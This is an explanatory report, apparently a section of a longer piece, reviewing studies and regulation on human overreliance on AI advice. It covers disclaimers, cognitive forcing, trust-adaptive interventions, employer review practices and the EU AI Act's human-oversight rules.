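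This result is less damning than the paper's title suggests. Students who saw no warning rejected the advice about 85% of the time, so a warning could not have made them much more cautious. The researchers had also written the cases to fit both diagnoses, so the experiment measured how readily students took advice, not whether they caught errors. The estimate is also imprecise, since the warning could plausibly have halved the odds of changing a diagnosis or more than doubled them.

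A disclaimer worked better in one part of an experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025). The researchers gave 400 people two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and asked them to judge by eye how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers asked them not to look anything up.

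One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. A second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted. The fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it, so they had to work it out. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implied answer |
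|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice (overreliance) | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Rejected right advice (underreliance) | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |

With plain advice, people followed 66% of right answers and 56% of wrong ones, so they could hardly tell them apart. The disclaimer widened the gap from 10 percentage points to 27. Highlighting and implied answers reduced overreliance more than the disclaimer did. People also seemed to reject more good advice with them, but that increase could be due to chance.

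The evidence for the disclaimer is weak. Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of how often people followed right and wrong advice across the two tasks, and the disclaimer's effect was the only significant improvement. No group became significantly more accurate overall. On the jar task, the disclaimer did not clearly help people tell good advice from bad.

When the advice on the jars only implied an answer, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. They moved toward unhelpful advice much less often (57% of the time, down from 85%), but the same was true of helpful advice (67%, down from 91%). Relative to the time they had spent on their first answer, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw it in plain form.

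People can't tell from a general warning which answers to check. In a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues review, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three domains. In the cost-benefit model, such a description raises the chance of error that people expect for a few answers, which makes those answers worth checking. For example, a traveler who reads that an airline's chatbot often gets refund deadlines wrong knows to look them up.

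Specific warnings take more work to produce, because someone has to find out where the system fails and update the warnings when the system changes. They also can't help with errors that follow no pattern. Blanchard and colleagues consider the approach promising but the evidence limited.

An organization can also undermine its own warning by advertising its AI as reliable, and it can't count on a disclaimer to protect it from liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision that Blanchard and colleagues describe, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

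### Answering first, waiting or asking for advice

Doctors sometimes have to complete a checklist, pause, or rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis. Researchers call these measures "cognitive forcing" because they interrupt a quick judgment and make the person think at the moment of decision. Training, in contrast, comes before the work starts, and in the trial that NEJM Clinician summarizes, it did not solve the problem for doctors trained in AI.

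Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

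- They answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table shows what people did with meals on which the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
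| Got the whole replacement right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's whole suggestion | – | 30% | 26% |

Seeing wrong advice made people less accurate on the first choice, and cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of that loss. The drop in overreliance was statistically reliable for the first choice but not for the whole replacement. The three designs didn't differ reliably, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting.

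Overall, people in the cognitive forcing group chose the right ingredient to remove about as often as people who saw the suggestion at once (57% and 56%). Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the published averages puts their accuracy when the AI was right at 67%, compared with 72% for the other group.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Participants who liked or trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses a design by user satisfaction could therefore let more errors through.

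Buçinca and colleagues also found that cognitive forcing helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of whole replacements these people got right rose from 2% to 11%, compared with a rise from 3% to 6% among people with a low need for cognition. But both groups improved by a similar amount on the first choice alone, which was the simpler part of the task. The share they got right rose from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group.

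Most experiments on AI advice make participants answer before they see the advice, and Bo and colleagues point out that this is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Such experiments may therefore underestimate overreliance among people who go straight to a chatbot.

### Questions about the AI's plan

Later studies have tried other ways of making people think. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which questions prompting users to reason about an AI's answer helped them recognize flawed claims. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about an AI's plan, the steps it proposes for carrying out a request. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors.

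One group answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed, and another about what would happen if a key step changed. A third group answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none. The group asked only about assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, and the group asked only about changes missed the most. The difference between these two groups was reliable, but neither differed reliably from the group without questions. Users nevertheless found the questions about changes more helpful.

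A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict these results. In it, the odds of judging the AI's work correctly were less than half as high for people who considered the assumptions as for people who were given no questions. But this analysis ranks all four groups in exactly the reverse order of the simple averages, and it makes tasks with planted errors look easier, although participants did worse on them. This would happen if the researchers had accidentally coded correct judgments as incorrect in one of the analyses. If the mistake is in the adjusted analysis, that analysis supports the assumption questions. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the study is weak evidence for or against them.

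### Help that depends on the user's trust

Making everyone pause wastes the time of people who are already careful. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore intervened only when people reported very high or low trust in the AI. They gave science questions to laypeople and written cases to doctors. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

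Doctors' trust affected whether they accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The experiments tested different responses to these ratings. If someone's last rating was above 8, the AI either gave reasons why its answer might be wrong or made the person wait ten seconds before giving a final answer. If the rating was below 5, the AI either gave reasons for its answer or displayed "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before answering.

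Srinivasan and Thomason report that giving users reasons for the AI's answer when their trust was low reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%, mainly by addressing underreliance. Their measure adds the share of wrong advice that people accepted to the share of right advice that they rejected, so the figure doesn't mean 38% fewer mistakes. When trust was high, giving reasons against the answer reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. A forced pause also reduced overreliance, but the researchers tested it only on science questions. An "AI is thinking" message did not clearly help.

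These experiments used a simulated AI, but the approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1. When people's trust was high, they accepted 42.4% of its wrong answers when it gave a reason to doubt them and 56.4% when it didn't.

Outside a laboratory, the system would have to estimate how much someone trusts it. Participants rated their trust after every problem, just after learning whether the AI was right, but most chatbot users neither rate their trust nor learn whether each answer was right. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the interactions alone, even their best method was only moderately accurate. A system could instead detect behavior such as pasting whole paragraphs, which Liu and colleagues linked to overreliance. But some people in that study who overrelied heavily paused and questioned the chatbot before accepting its errors, so a system that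 treated hesitation as a sign of care would have missed them.

### What an employer can require

Employers can change people's incentives and the path an answer takes before anyone acts on it. The evidence differs considerably between measures.

| Measure | What it changes | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding checks | The worker's reason to check | Mixed results from paying for correct answers; a larger effect when people also got feedback | The bonus, plus good advice rejected if the payment rule favors doing so |
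| Planting known errors | The chance that checking will pay off | A mathematical argument by Yin and colleagues | Time spent finding and removing the planted errors |
| Sampling outputs | What the organization knows about the error rate | Reviews of past cases have exposed poor systems, such as the sepsis tool | Reviewers' time; most errors outside the sample remain |
| Required review by stakes | Whether anyone can act on an answer without a further check | The Swedish breast-screening trial, which tested a risk-based rule together with AI | A second reviewer's time |

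Planting errors also lets the employer measure directly how well a reviewer checks, because the employer knows where the errors are and can count the share she catches. But someone must remove any that she misses before anyone uses the work.

Sampling is better at revealing a bad system than at stopping individual mistakes. Suppose an employee carefully checks 100 of 10,000 AI answers. If 2% are wrong, she has about an 87% chance of finding at least one error, but on average 198 of the 200 errors will remain. If only one answer in 1,000 is wrong, she will probably find no errors.

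Required review, as in the Swedish trial, doesn't depend on anyone feeling doubtful. But a second reviewer adds little if she assumes that someone else has already checked, as some readers of court documents do.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk.

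These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to move the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. These systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The rules for high-risk AI built into products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. Neither set of rules would ordinarily cover an employee who uses a general chatbot to format footnotes.

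Awareness alone may help little, as it did for the students in Skitka's experiment. The requirement that overseers understand a system's limitations looks more useful, because a provider could partly meet it with specific descriptions of where the system fails, like those Cabrera and colleagues tested.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, find that the Act gives providers little practical guidance. They turn the Act's requirements into a checklist of questions for companies that build recruitment systems.

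Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, this doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, even though a false match there could have especially serious consequences.

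### Deciding where to slow people down

If an office's staff read 1,000 AI answers a day, a 30-second wait before each one takes up more than eight hours of working time. People may also learn to ignore an interruption they see constantly, as Bo and colleagues warn about permanent disclaimers. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, giving users reasons to doubt the AI generally helped less when done with every answer than when done only at moments of high trust.

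If only 20 of the 1,000 answers could do serious harm, waiting before only those 20 would take ten minutes. But someone has to identify them in advance, which is easy for a drug dose or a face match and much harder for a detail whose importance becomes clear only later. After finishing their review, Deloitte's staff used AI to complete footnotes, a task few people would have classified as high-stakes. A rule requiring review of the whole report would have covered the footnotes, but the reviewer would still have had to decide what to check in 237 pages.
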